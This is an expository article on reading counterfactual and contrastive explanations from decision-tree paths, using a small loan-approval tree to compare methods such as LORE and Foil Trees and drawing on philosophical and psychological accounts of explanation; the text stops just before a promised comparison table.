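# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations read from decision-tree paths

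## Trees, surrogate models and contrastive questions

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are closely related ways to explain a single output of a computer model. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ, as in "with a higher income you would have got the loan". A contrastive explanation answers a question like "why this output rather than that one?" Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Decision trees are convenient for finding both kinds of explanation because they reach every output through a chain of explicit tests. Comparing the chain for one input with a chain that leads to another output shows the tests on which they differ.

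The models concerned are classifiers, functions that take a list of features describing a case and return one of a fixed set of labels. For a loan application, the features might be the applicant's age, job and income, and the labels might be "grant" and "refuse". Most classifiers are produced by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the function until its labels fit a collection of past cases. Nobody writes the rules down, so even the lender may not know why an applicant was refused.

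### A small loan tree

A decision tree consists of nodes and leaves. Each node holds a split condition, a test on the input such as "income at most 900". Each result of the test leads to another node or to a leaf, where the tree assigns an output. The first node is the root, and a path is the chain of split conditions from the root to one leaf. Every input follows exactly one path. The conditions along a path form a rule that any input satisfying all of them gets the output at that leaf.

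Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use a tree with three features to illustrate their method, LORE. They list the four paths that end in a granted loan. Every other combination ends in a refusal, and that settles the whole layout:

- Age at most 25
  - Clerk
    - Income at most 900: refuse
    - Income above 900: grant
  - Any other job
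    - Age at most 17: refuse
    - Age above 17: grant
- Age above 25
  - Income at most 1500
    - Clerk: refuse
    - Any other job: grant
  - Income above 1500: grant

(The incomes are bare numbers; the example has no currency.)

Guidotti and colleagues describe an applicant who is 22 years old, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The root tests whether age is at most 25. It is, so the next test concerns the job. Because the applicant is a clerk, the test after that is whether income is at most 900. It is, and the leaf is a refusal. This decision used three of the tree's six tests and did not involve the thresholds of 17 and 1500.

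A tree this small is easy to check for mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) quotes the remark that "understandable models have understandable flaws." Here, a clerk aged 16 with an income of 950 gets the loan, while a 16-year-old in any other job does not, which is presumably not what a lender would want.

### Three answers for one applicant

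Suppose the applicant asks why the loan was refused. One answer is the whole path: you are 25 or younger, you are a clerk, and your income is 900 or less. These conditions are true and together guarantee the refusal, but the list doesn't show which one would have had to be different for the loan to be approved. Three conditions are still easy to read, but paths can be much longer. When Guidotti and colleagues fitted a single tree to all the cases in a test set (a fifth of each dataset), the tree reached a depth of twelve on two of their three datasets.

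Another answer is a ranking of features. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a weight for its contribution to the model's prediction. For this applicant, the ranking might be income first, job second and age third. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) give an example in which a system denies someone credit, and annual income and loan amount have the largest weights. From these weights, the applicant cannot tell whether changing one of the two would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fall short.

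The prediction also differs from the decision. A lender's model typically produces a score, such as an estimated probability of default, and the lender applies a cut-off to make the decision. In one of the SHAP explanations that Fernández-Loría and colleagues print, the loan amount accounts for roughly 2.5 percentage points of a person's estimated default risk. If a lender refused everyone above 10 percent, an applicant at 18 percent would still be refused without those 2.5 points, however high the loan amount ranked. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a defect in the weighting methods, whose designers never meant them to explain decisions.

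The remaining answer is counterfactual: if your income had been above 900, you would have got the loan. It gives one feature and a threshold, and anyone with access to the tree can verify it by changing the income from 800 to 901, leaving age and job alone, and following the tests again. But the threshold is 900 only because of the applicant's age and job, which the answer doesn't mention. A 30-year-old clerk who raised their income from 800 to 901 would still be refused, because the threshold for clerks over 25 is 1500.

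### Fact, foil and counterfactual

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, describes contrastive questions using two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the event that occurred, and the foil is the event that did not occur and with which the questioner contrasts it. For the young clerk, the fact is the refusal and the foil is the loan. With only two labels there is only one possible foil, but with more outputs someone has to work out which foil the questioner had in mind, since people often leave it unspoken. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) points out that the causes that explain a fact against one foil will generally not explain it against another.

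A contrastive explanation answers the question "why the fact rather than the foil?" Here the fact and the foil are two outputs for the same input. Someone might also ask why the bank refused them but accepted their neighbour, or why it refused them this year but accepted them last year. Miller reports a classification that separates these questions because they compare different things.

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation in this field comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Under this definition, an output occurred because certain variables had certain values, and a different output would have followed if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 would have received an offer at £45,000. Ideally,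 the explanation changes as little as possible. Fernández-Loría and colleagues build one form of this requirement into their definition: the set of changed inputs must be irreducible, meaning that changing only some of them would not have changed the decision.

Both groups limit the causal claim to what the system does with its inputs. The claim does not imply that people with higher incomes repay their loans more reliably, and it would be just as true if the system's designers had got that relationship wrong.

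People often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations, as *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out, and inconsistent terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for what Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, to avoid a clash with the statistical meaning of "counterfactual". Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a hypothetical outcome (the loan), from the counterfactual, which is a hypothetical cause (an income above 900).

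A contrastive explanation has to cite something that separates the fact from the foil. A counterfactual explanation has to name changes that would have produced the other output, which can demand more. Miller discusses an algorithm that sorts pictures of arthropods. A good answer to why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider" is that the animal has six legs. The answer need not mention eyes or wings. But giving the animal eight legs might not be enough to get the label "spider" if the algorithm also uses eyes and wings, and a counterfactual explanation would then have to include those as well. For the young clerk, "because your income was not above 900" and "if it had been above 900, you would have got the loan" happen to carry nearly the same information. This is probably why writers on decision trees so often treat the terms as interchangeable.

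### Why a neural network has no such list of tests

A neural network can sort the same applicants, but it uses layers of arithmetic. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the age, the income and a numerical code for the job by weights fixed in training, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In a ReLU network, a very common type, this function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer does the same to the results of the first, and so on until the output. Since every feature normally enters every sum, no step corresponds to a test such as "income at most 900". Printing the weights would not help the applicant. Wachter and colleagues note that a modern model's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which is very hard to convey to a layperson in a form they could reason with.

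Strictly speaking, an equivalent tree does exist. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, claimed that any neural network can be rewritten as a decision tree with no loss of accuracy, and Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved an exact equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks, those in which information flows only from input to output. The construction is simple enough to sketch. A first-layer unit is active when its sum is positive, that is, when

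w · x + b > 0,

where x is the list of input values, w the unit's weights and b its constant. This is a yes-or-no test, so it can serve as a node. Once it is settled which units in the first layer are active, the sums in the second layer are again plain weighted sums of the original inputs, and they supply the next tests. When the state of every unit is settled, the entire network reduces to one linear formula, and that formula goes into the leaf.

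Such a tree would be of little use to the young clerk. Its tests have the form "0.4 × age + 0.002 × income − 1.3 (if a clerk) > 5" (the numbers are invented). These tests are called oblique splits, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) warns that they are harder to interpret, especially when many features carry weight. Size is also a problem. A layer of n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, so a toy network with two layers of ten units could need up to 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million, though many of the patterns may never occur. Villani and McBurney call the resulting tree a white-box model that lets us fully comprehend the network's behaviour, but concede that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. The tree is provably exact, but a person surely could not comprehend it for anything larger than a toy network.

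With large language models, it is unclear even what the tree's tests should be about. Their input is text, which is not divided into columns such as "income". In a transformer, the architecture behind most of these models, what the model has learned is spread across many components, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes how single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers looking for the "features" that networks compute with have not settled what a feature is, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts this among the most significant open questions in the field.

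### The tree as model and the tree as surrogate

A lender may run each application through the loan tree itself. The tree is then the model, and the young clerk's path is the actual procedure that led to the refusal. Or the lender may use a neural network, and someone may train the tree to reproduce the network's outputs, which makes the tree a surrogate. A global surrogate is supposed to match the network everywhere, and a local one only for inputs close to a particular case. Guidotti and colleagues build their trees as local surrogates. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) also uses a local surrogate, a tree trained to separate the foil from all other outputs for inputs near the one being explained.

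When the tree is the model, the sentence about an income above 900 follows from the tests that made the decision. When the tree is a surrogate, the same seven leaves yield the same sentence, but it is a conjecture about another system. Vidal and Ferry distinguish transparency, where people can inspect the model directly, from explainability, where a separate technique produces an account afterwards. They add that such accounts can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

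The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, which is how well its outputs agree with the original model's on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the correct labels, so a surrogate that copies all of a network's outputs, including its errors, has perfect fidelity. Fidelity depends on the set of inputs, and researchers choose that set differently. Van der Waa and colleagues use test data held out from the tree's training, while Guidotti and colleagues use the cases the tree was trained on. State and colleagues also define fidelity for a single leaf, as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output as the leaf for inputs that reach it.

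A surrogate with high fidelity can still give a wrong counterfactual. Suppose the loan tree agrees with a lender's network on 95 of 100 applicants, including the young clerk. The counterfactual describes a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 901, who may not be among the 100. If the network's outputs for young clerks switch at 1100, the five disagreements could all be clerks with incomes between 900 and 1100. The clerk who raised their income to 901 because of the tree would then be refused again. Guidotti and colleagues therefore test counterfactuals separately by constructing the altered input and checking whether the tree and the original model agree on it. Their counterfactual validity is the share of counterfactuals read from a surrogate that also change the original model's output.

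A sentence like "had your income been above 900" raises the question of what a person learns from being shown that difference, even when the tree is the model. If the tree is a surrogate for a network, there is also the question of whether the network's output would have changed along with the tree's.

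## Why people explain by contrast

Almost any event has far more causes than anyone could list, and an explainer can tell from a contrast which of them the questioner wants to hear about. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses the example of a famine in India. An Indian peasant may put it down to the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not stocking enough food. Both are causes, but Lipton argues that the two people are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why India, rather than another country, has one.

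### The Difference Condition

Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, along with the causes of each of these, back to the birth of the driver's grandmother, so every answer is partial. A questioner who adds "rather than" asks only for information that would not also have applied to the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford.

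Lipton objects that this test accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. But it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

Lipton had set out an alternative in 1990, in the essay *Contrastive Explanation*, which defends the view that people explain events by giving their causes. He called it the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that helped to cause P, and there must be no counterpart to it, or "corresponding event", among the things that led to not-Q.

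In the example, P is Lewis's going to Monash and not-Q is his not going to Oxford. The invitation from Monash is a cause of P, and the corresponding event would be an invitation from Oxford. The condition holds if Oxford did not invite him; otherwise, the explanation has to come from some other difference.

The condition also gives sensible results for the loan tree. Suppose a teacher with the same age and income as the young clerk applies and gets the loan. The difference in their jobs explains why the bank refused the clerk rather than the teacher. The clerk's low income is also one of the causes of the refusal, but it can't explain this contrast, because the teacher's income is just as low.

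This example is easy because it compares two actual applicants. Lipton modelled his account on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. He admits that the account works smoothly only where there are two such cases. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with, so it is hard to say which "corresponding event" is absent. The clerk who asks "why a refusal rather than a loan?" has the same problem, with one application and one outcome. A decision tree supplies the corresponding event, because the counterpart of "income at most 900" is the other result of the same test.

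Lipton leaves other questions open, including what to say when there are several differences, some of which work against each other. He also suggests that people who ask about someone else are often really asking about a single case. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill may want to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well. Such a question runs backwards, from a different outcome to different causes, and rarely has a definite answer. For example, it is unclear whether anyone would have struck the match if it had not lit. For the loan tree, the backward question is what would have been different if the clerk had got the loan. It has four possible answers, one for each path that ends in a loan.

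### Can the contrast be dropped?

Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, gave contrast an even larger role. He concluded that a plain why-question is incomplete until someone supplies the alternatives, which he called the contrast class. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) recounts his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" might explain why he didn't throw the apple away, but not why he ate it rather than another fruit.

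Dennis Temple and David-Hillel Ruben thought that contrastive explanations could be reduced to ordinary ones. For Temple, explaining "P rather than Q" just means explaining "P and not Q", with each half explained separately. Ruben's version adds a link between the halves, roughly that P's occurring prevented Q from occurring. If either is right, an account of the foil, Q, adds little.

Lipton's best-known reply is that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If explaining the contrast included explaining the fact, as Temple and Ruben hold, the contrast could never be easier to explain. John Carroll answered that the preference does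 explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept and offers a counterexample. A man who is stabbing his own hand says that putting it in a fire would hurt more. This might explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing his hand.

A weaker form of the reduction can still hold. Christopher Hitchcock proposed that explaining "P rather than Q" means explaining P while taking for granted that one of the two happened. Given that Lipton was going to see one of the plays, his taste is enough to explain why he saw that one rather than the other. Gijsbers builds on this to reconcile the two camps by treating a contrastive explanation as a fragment of the full explanation, which one would get by answering every possible contrast. Nobody ever gives a full explanation, so the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "explanation".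 Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, likewise describes a position on which the dispute is merely linguistic.

This seems right, and it creates a problem for classifiers with only two labels. A contrast narrows a question by setting some alternatives aside, but "Why a refusal rather than a loan?" sets nothing aside, since every application ends in one or the other. Ruben called "why did it occur rather than not?" a "tedious pleonasm" for "why did it occur?" So when the clerk hears only about income, it is because a person or an algorithm picked one of the four paths to a loan and compared the clerk's path with it, not because the question included the words "rather than a loan". If the bank could also pass an application to a loan officer, then "refused rather than passed to an officer" would narrow the question.

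### What psychologists found

Philosophers mostly argue about which explanations are good, while psychologists have studied what people ask and say. Miller's survey introduced much of this psychological work to AI researchers.

Denis Hilton treated explanation as a kind of conversation. He distinguished finding the cause of an event from telling somebody about it, where the usual rules of conversation apply and the speaker is expected to be truthful, clear and relevant, and to say no more than the listener needs. Someone who asks about a fire already knows that there is oxygen in the air, so a good answer mentions the spark. On this model, the explainer has to know what the listener takes for granted and what surprised them. The foil is often what the listener had expected.

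Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (not the Miller who wrote the survey) asked where such expectations come from. According to their 1986 norm theory, an event brings its own alternatives to mind after it happens, and people find it easier to imagine away something exceptional than something routine. In one of their scenarios, a man who almost never picks up hitchhikers gives one a lift and is robbed, and the same thing happens to a man who often picks them up. A large majority of respondents expected the first man to feel more regret, although both men had done the same thing and suffered the same loss.

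Ruth Byrne's work on counterfactual thought also shows that when people complete a sentence that begins "if only", they tend to undo actions rather than failures to act, and things the person could control rather than things they could not. In a run of unrelated events, they tend to undo the most recent. These tendencies reflect how people imagine alternatives, not how strongly each event caused the outcome, since an uncontrollable event can be just as necessary to an outcome as a controllable one.

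Ann McGill and Jill Klein distinguished two ways of judging a possible cause. In contrastive reasoning, a person compares the case with others in which the outcome didn't occur and looks for what was different. In counterfactual reasoning, the person asks whether the outcome would still have occurred without the suspected cause. The clerk reasons contrastively when thinking about the teacher and counterfactually when wondering about a higher income. The two methods can identify different causes, as they do here.

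Tania Lombrozo tested how much people like simple explanations. She told participants about an alien with two symptoms, which could be caused by a single disease or by two separate diseases, one for each symptom. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. She then told them how common each disease was, and varied the frequencies so that having both separate diseases was sometimes more likely than having the single one. People switched to the two diseases only when the evidence for them was disproportionately strong, and those who stuck with an unlikely single disease went on to overestimate how common it was.

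### From human explanations to computed ones

Miller drew four conclusions for AI. Explanations are contrastive. People select a few causes from many, and their selection is biased. Citing causes works better than citing probabilities. Explaining is social, because an explainer fits the answer to what they believe the listener knows. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He also thought contrast helps engineers, because a contrastive question shows what the person didn't know, and answering it takes less work than giving every cause.

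He later worked out a formal version using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. The answer to a contrastive question is a pair of different values of the same variable (or group of variables), one that helped cause the fact and one that would have helped cause the foil. This makes Lipton's "corresponding event" precise, and it covers both imagined foils and comparisons of two actual cases. For the clerk's own refusal, a suitable pair is an income of at most 900 and an income above 900. For the clerk and the teacher, it is their two jobs. This approach requires somebody to supply the variables and equations first. A decision tree already has its tests written out, but for a neural network, choosing the variables is a large part of the problem.

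Papers on decision trees often move quickly from findings about people to an algorithm. In *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues cite cognitive science for the claim that human explanations are contrastive. They infer that explaining a fact means answering "why P rather than Q?", then compute counterfactual explanations for classifiers. They hypothesise that classifiers will seem more trustworthy if they explain their output with both the path itself and a counterfactual. They also criticise an earlier method of producing varied counterfactuals because it came with no test of whether people understood the results.

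People explain things to each other by contrast, but this does not show that a contrast computed from a model will help them understand the model. One reason is that a human explainer picks a difference that is abnormal, controllable or new to the listener, which makes the contrast useful. The method of Stepin and colleagues uses none of these criteria. It ranks the candidate paths by how many of the tree's conditions separate them from the input's own path, and breaks ties at random.

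Another gap is in what the listener already knows. When Lewis says that Monash invited him, his listener knows how academic visits work and can fill in the rest. An applicant who hears "if your income had been above 900" usually knows nothing about the tree, so cannot fill in the conditions on age and job that the sentence leaves out.

People's preference for an explanation is weak evidence of understanding. Lombrozo's participants liked the simpler explanation even when it was less likely to be true, and believed wrong things as a result. Lewis makes a similar point about a man who thinks that a good explanation of any current event must reveal the doings of the CIA. If the CIA had nothing to do with it, one should tell him so, because telling him what he hopes to hear has no merit. Lewis does see merit in "addressing the right question". A correct counterfactual can fail in two of the ways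 he lists, by giving true information that the person already has or true information about something else.

The argument from human conversation is a good reason to try contrastive explanations and test them on people. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations of software agents on people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and felt they understood more. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

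### When nobody states the foil

A friend can usually guess an unstated foil from the situation, whereas a program needs a procedure. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* proposes one for home automation, where rules such as "if the room is above 25°C and someone is in it, turn on the fan" control the devices. When a user asks why something happened, the program scores every other rule on how likely it is that the user expected that rule to act. The score for a rule rises if

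- its conditions resemble those of the rule that did act,
- the user wrote it,
- it acts often, or
- the system has explained it to the user before.

The program measures how similar two rules are by dividing the number of conditions they share by the number of distinct conditions across both. If the air conditioning rule requires a room above 25°C, someone in the room and a summer month, and the fan's rule has two of those conditions and no others, the similarity is 2/3. The program combines the four scores and takes the top rule's action as the foil. Tests in four scenarios showed that this is feasible, but not that the program's guesses match what users had in mind.

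An answer can name a foil without being contrastive in Lipton's sense. If one action occurred and the user had expected another, the program's template gives all the conditions of the rule that triggered the action. For the air conditioning, these are the temperature, the person in the room and the summer month. The first two are also conditions for the fan, so by the Difference Condition they can't explain why the air conditioning came on rather than the fan.

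Some systems record conflicts explicitly, which makes the foil easier to find. In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, Borg and Bex (2021) use networks of arguments in which some arguments attack others. Their example, adapted from a Dutch police application, concerns complaints about fraudulent web shops. A retracted complaint supports the conclusion that the usual rule for starting an investigation doesn't apply, and it also counts against the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. The explanation of a contrast is what the case for the fact and the case against the foil have in common, which here is the retraction. If the user hasn't given a foil, the system can find one from the recorded conflicts.

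Winikoff gives an exact rule for which foils are eligible. His agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which choose actions using stored goals, plans and information about their surroundings. A tree of goals, rather than a decision tree, represents their choices. At some nodes the agent carries out all the branches, and at others it picks one. Intuitively, an eligible foil is an action that the agent could have taken instead of the one it took. Checking every possible course of action would be laborious, so the rule uses the shape of the tree. The fact and the foil must both lie below a node where the agent picks one branch, and each must be a possible first action on its own branch.

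In Winikoff's example, an agent has to get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent starts by fetching its own. The eligible foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not eligible, because the agent would have had to go there first. The full answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" contains six items, including that Ann was out and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" contains only two of them, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent ranks using it above using a colleague's.

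If the user names no foil, Winikoff's agent works out the answer for every eligible foil instead of guessing one, and gives all the answers together. It leaves out an item only if it is irrelevant to every foil. This covers every eligible foil but loses much of the brevity that made contrast attractive because, on Gijsbers's account, adding up the contrasts leads back towards the full explanation.

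Choosing a single foil keeps the answer short, but the choice can be wrong. Gijsbers retells the story of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest had wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The priest could at least tell that he had the wrong answer and ask again, but a loan applicant may not be able to. Suppose the clerk asks "why did you refuse me?" with the teacher in mind, and the bank's program returns the answer that an income above 900 would have secured the loan. This is true of the tree, but nothing in the answer shows that the program used the wrong foil. The clerk could easily conclude that the teacher must earn more.

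## How a counterfactual is read from two paths

Suppose the lender runs every application through the loan tree, so the tree is the model. When the young clerk asks why the bank refused the loan, a program could compare the clerk's path with any of four paths that lead to a loan. It has to choose one or more of these paths and then decide which of their split conditions to mention. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, which can give different answers for the same applicant and tree.

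### Removing the shared nodes

Van der Waa and colleagues use a rule based on the tree's layout. Their method, Foil Trees, first trains a tree to imitate another model, but the steps that follow work on any decision tree:

1. Find the fact leaf, where the input ends up.
2. Find the foil leaf with the fewest nodes between it and the fact leaf.
3. List the nodes above each leaf and remove those that appear in both lists.
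4. Merge the remaining tests on the same feature into a single condition.

Removing every shared node would leave nothing to tell the young clerk, because the clerk's leaf and the leaf for young clerks with incomes above 900 lie directly below the same node and so share every node above them. But van der Waa and colleagues also describe the rule in terms of the lowest common ancestor, the last node that both paths pass through. From that node downwards, they keep the conditions that hold for the foil leaf but not for the fact leaf. Here that node is the test of whether income is at most 900, so the answer is "income above 900".

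The rule works less well on some other paths, where it includes conditions the applicant already meets. For example, the path to a loan for people aged 18 to 25 who are not clerks splits from the clerk's path at the job test, then tests whether age is at most 17. The rule returns "another job, and over 17". The clerk is 22, so the second condition is already true, but a listener could easily think it would have to change. The rule includes this condition because it compares the two paths with each other and doesn't check the conditions against the applicant.

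The nearest foil leaf may also be a poor choice if it covers only a few cases or if the tree is often wrong there. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest weighting each edge of the tree and choosing the foil leaf with the smallest total weight. If every weight is one, this is the nearest-leaf rule. If edges to more accurate nodes have lower weights, the search can choose a more reliable leaf over a nearer one, although the explanation may get longer. A software package for the method, *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, lets the user choose the closest leaf, the one with the most samples of the foil output, the most informative one or a random one.

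The nearest-leaf rule produced short explanations, averaging 1.33 conditions across three small datasets and four kinds of model. On the diabetes dataset, the average for three of the models was slightly below one because the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and returned an empty explanation.

### Counting falsified conditions

Guidotti and colleagues do check each path against the applicant. A falsified condition is a split condition on a path to the foil that the input does not satisfy. For a path q and an input x, the number of falsified conditions is

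nf(q, x) = the number of conditions in q that are false for x.

LORE goes through all the paths that end in a different output and computes this number for each. It keeps the path with the lowest number so far, or several paths if they tie. The young clerk, aged 22 with an income of 800, gets these results:

- Clerk, 25 or under, income above 900: one falsified condition (income).
- Other job, 18 to 25: one (job).
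- Other job, over 25, income at most 1500: two (age and job).
- Over 25, income above 1500: two (age and income).

LORE therefore returns two rules, one with a higher income and one with a different job. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both, but "grant" is clearly meant.) For each rule, LORE also constructs an altered applicant by moving every feature that fails the rule just past the nearest bound. One is a 22-year-old clerk with an income slightly above 900, and the other is a 22-year-old with another job and an income of 800. The second rule still includes "over 17", but comparing its altered applicant with the real one shows that only the job has to differ.

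Each foil path is already a complete rule, so the program only has to test each condition on each foil path. The number of tests is at most the number of foil leaves multiplied by the depth of the tree. The program doesn't need to walk through the tree from one leaf to the other, dropping a condition at each step up and adding one at each step down, which Guidotti and colleagues mention as another way to work out the changes.

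The number of falsified conditions, nf, depends on how conditions are counted. Guidotti and colleagues write "above 17 and at most 25" as a single condition on age. If a path listed "at most 25" and "at most 17" separately, a 30-year-old would falsify both, although only one feature would have to change. With one condition per feature, nf is the number of features that have to change. On a German credit dataset, LORE's counterfactual rules had about 1.8 falsified conditions on average.

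This count ignores the size of the changes. A clerk who earns 899 and one who earns nothing each fail one condition on the path for young clerks with higher incomes. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) still uses the count. It first ranks training cases that have a different output by their similarity to the input, then picks the rules from those cases that need the fewest changes of split condition. It also returns the training cases, so the user sees an example for each rule.

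### Distances between leaves, computed in advance

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Desiderata for Interpretability*, do most of the computation before anyone asks a question. They collect the distinct conditions from the tree's nodes. The loan tree has five, because the job test occurs twice. On each path, a condition is true, false, or not applicable because the path doesn't use that feature. From this they compute a matrix of distances between leaves, which shows how many changes it takes to get from one leaf to another and what they are. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, add that a feature that appears on only one of the two paths contributes zero to the distance.

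A simplified version for the loan tree counts the features for which the two paths have no allowed value in common. Each row is a leaf where the tree refuses a loan, and each column is a leaf where it grants one.

| | Clerk, 25 or under, above 900 | Other job, 18 to 25 | Other job, over 25, at most 1500 | Over 25, above 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, 25 or under, at most 900 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
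| Other job, 17 or under | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk, over 25, at most 1500 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is the young clerk's, and it agrees with LORE's count. The middle row is less reliable. For a 16-year-old shop assistant with an income of 500, the matrix lists the leaf for young clerks with incomes above 900 as one change away. Only the job conflicts, because income doesn't appear on the shop assistant's path and so adds nothing to the distance. But if the 16-year-old became a clerk and still had an income of 500, they still wouldn't get a loan.

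Everyone at a leaf shares the same row of this simplified matrix, wherever they are within the leaf, so an entry is a lower bound on the number of features a particular person would have to change. Finding the actual number requires checking the conditions against that person's feature values, as LORE does.

A tree with n leaves has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of leaves. The loan tree has 21, of which only the 12 in the table pair a refusal with a loan, but a tree with a thousand leaves has 499,500. Once the matrix exists, answering a question only requires finding the applicant's leaf and reading its row, which suits a conversation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* describes Glass-Box, a voice assistant that explains the decisions of a tree trained on German credit data. A user who asks "why?" gets the shortest counterfactual first, and asking again gives further ones with more changes. The user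 can also ask for a counterfactual that changes a given feature or one that leaves it alone.

### Projecting the applicant onto a leaf

A path in the loan tree sets a lower bound, an upper bound, both or neither for each numerical feature. The inputs that reach its leaf therefore fill a box in feature space, the space with one axis for each feature. One can look for a counterfactual by finding the point in each foil box closest to the applicant and picking the best of these points.

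Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, do this for trees that describe the behaviour of software agents. Let x_f be the input's value for feature f, and let l_f and u_f be the box's lower and upper bounds. The closest point s has the values

s_f = l_f if x_f < l_f, u_f if x_f > u_f, and x_f otherwise.

So a value that is already within the bounds stays as it is, and a value outside them moves to the nearest bound. To compare years with money, Bewley and Lawry divide each change by r_f, the range of that feature in the data:

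δ_f = (s_f − x_f) / r_f.

They then choose a foil leaf in two stages. They keep the leaves with the fewest nonzero δ_f, then take the one among these with the smallest Euclidean distance, √(Σ δ_f²). The first stage favours short explanations, which Euclidean distance alone would not do. The second breaks ties and avoids unnecessarily large changes.

One agent is a simulated car on a straight road. In one situation it accelerates to the right, and the tree's rule for this action covers positions from 1.1 to 1.32 and speeds from 0.021 to 0.045. The closest counterfactual is that the car would have accelerated to the left if its speed had been 0.045 or more. The position doesn't have to change, so the counterfactual leaves it out.

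If LORE's conditions are merged by feature, counting the falsified conditions is the same as Bewley and Lawry's first stage. LORE then uses distance to break ties. For the young clerk, suppose the applicants' ages span 60 years, their incomes span 3000, and the job is coded as 0 for a clerk and 1 for anything else. The formula gives 900 as the closest income, but the tree still predicts a refusal at 900, so the clerk needs 901 if incomes are whole numbers. The distance for this change is 101/3000, or about 0.03. A change of job has a distance of 1, so LORE chooses the higher income.

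The change of income counts as smaller than the change of job partly because of how the features are coded. A change of job covers the entire range of its feature, however similar the two jobs are, whereas a change of income usually covers a small part of its range. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) recommend that the user choose the weights according to each feature's range and how difficult a change seems. The user has to judge that difficulty because it can't be determined from the geometry.

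### Close in features, far apart in the tree

A second applicant is also a clerk, aged 26 with an income of 950. Because the applicant is over 25, the path goes right at the root. It ends in a refusal because the income is at most 1500 and the applicant is a clerk. At age 25, the same applicant would be in the left half of the tree, where a clerk only needs an income above 900, and would get the loan. A one-year change in age reverses the decision, even though the two leaves are six edges apart, on opposite sides of the root.

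The table compares the paths to a loan for both clerks. "Nodes" is the number of nodes between the applicant's leaf and the foil leaf, and "changes" is the number of features that have to change. The distances use the same ranges as before, with whole years and whole units of income.

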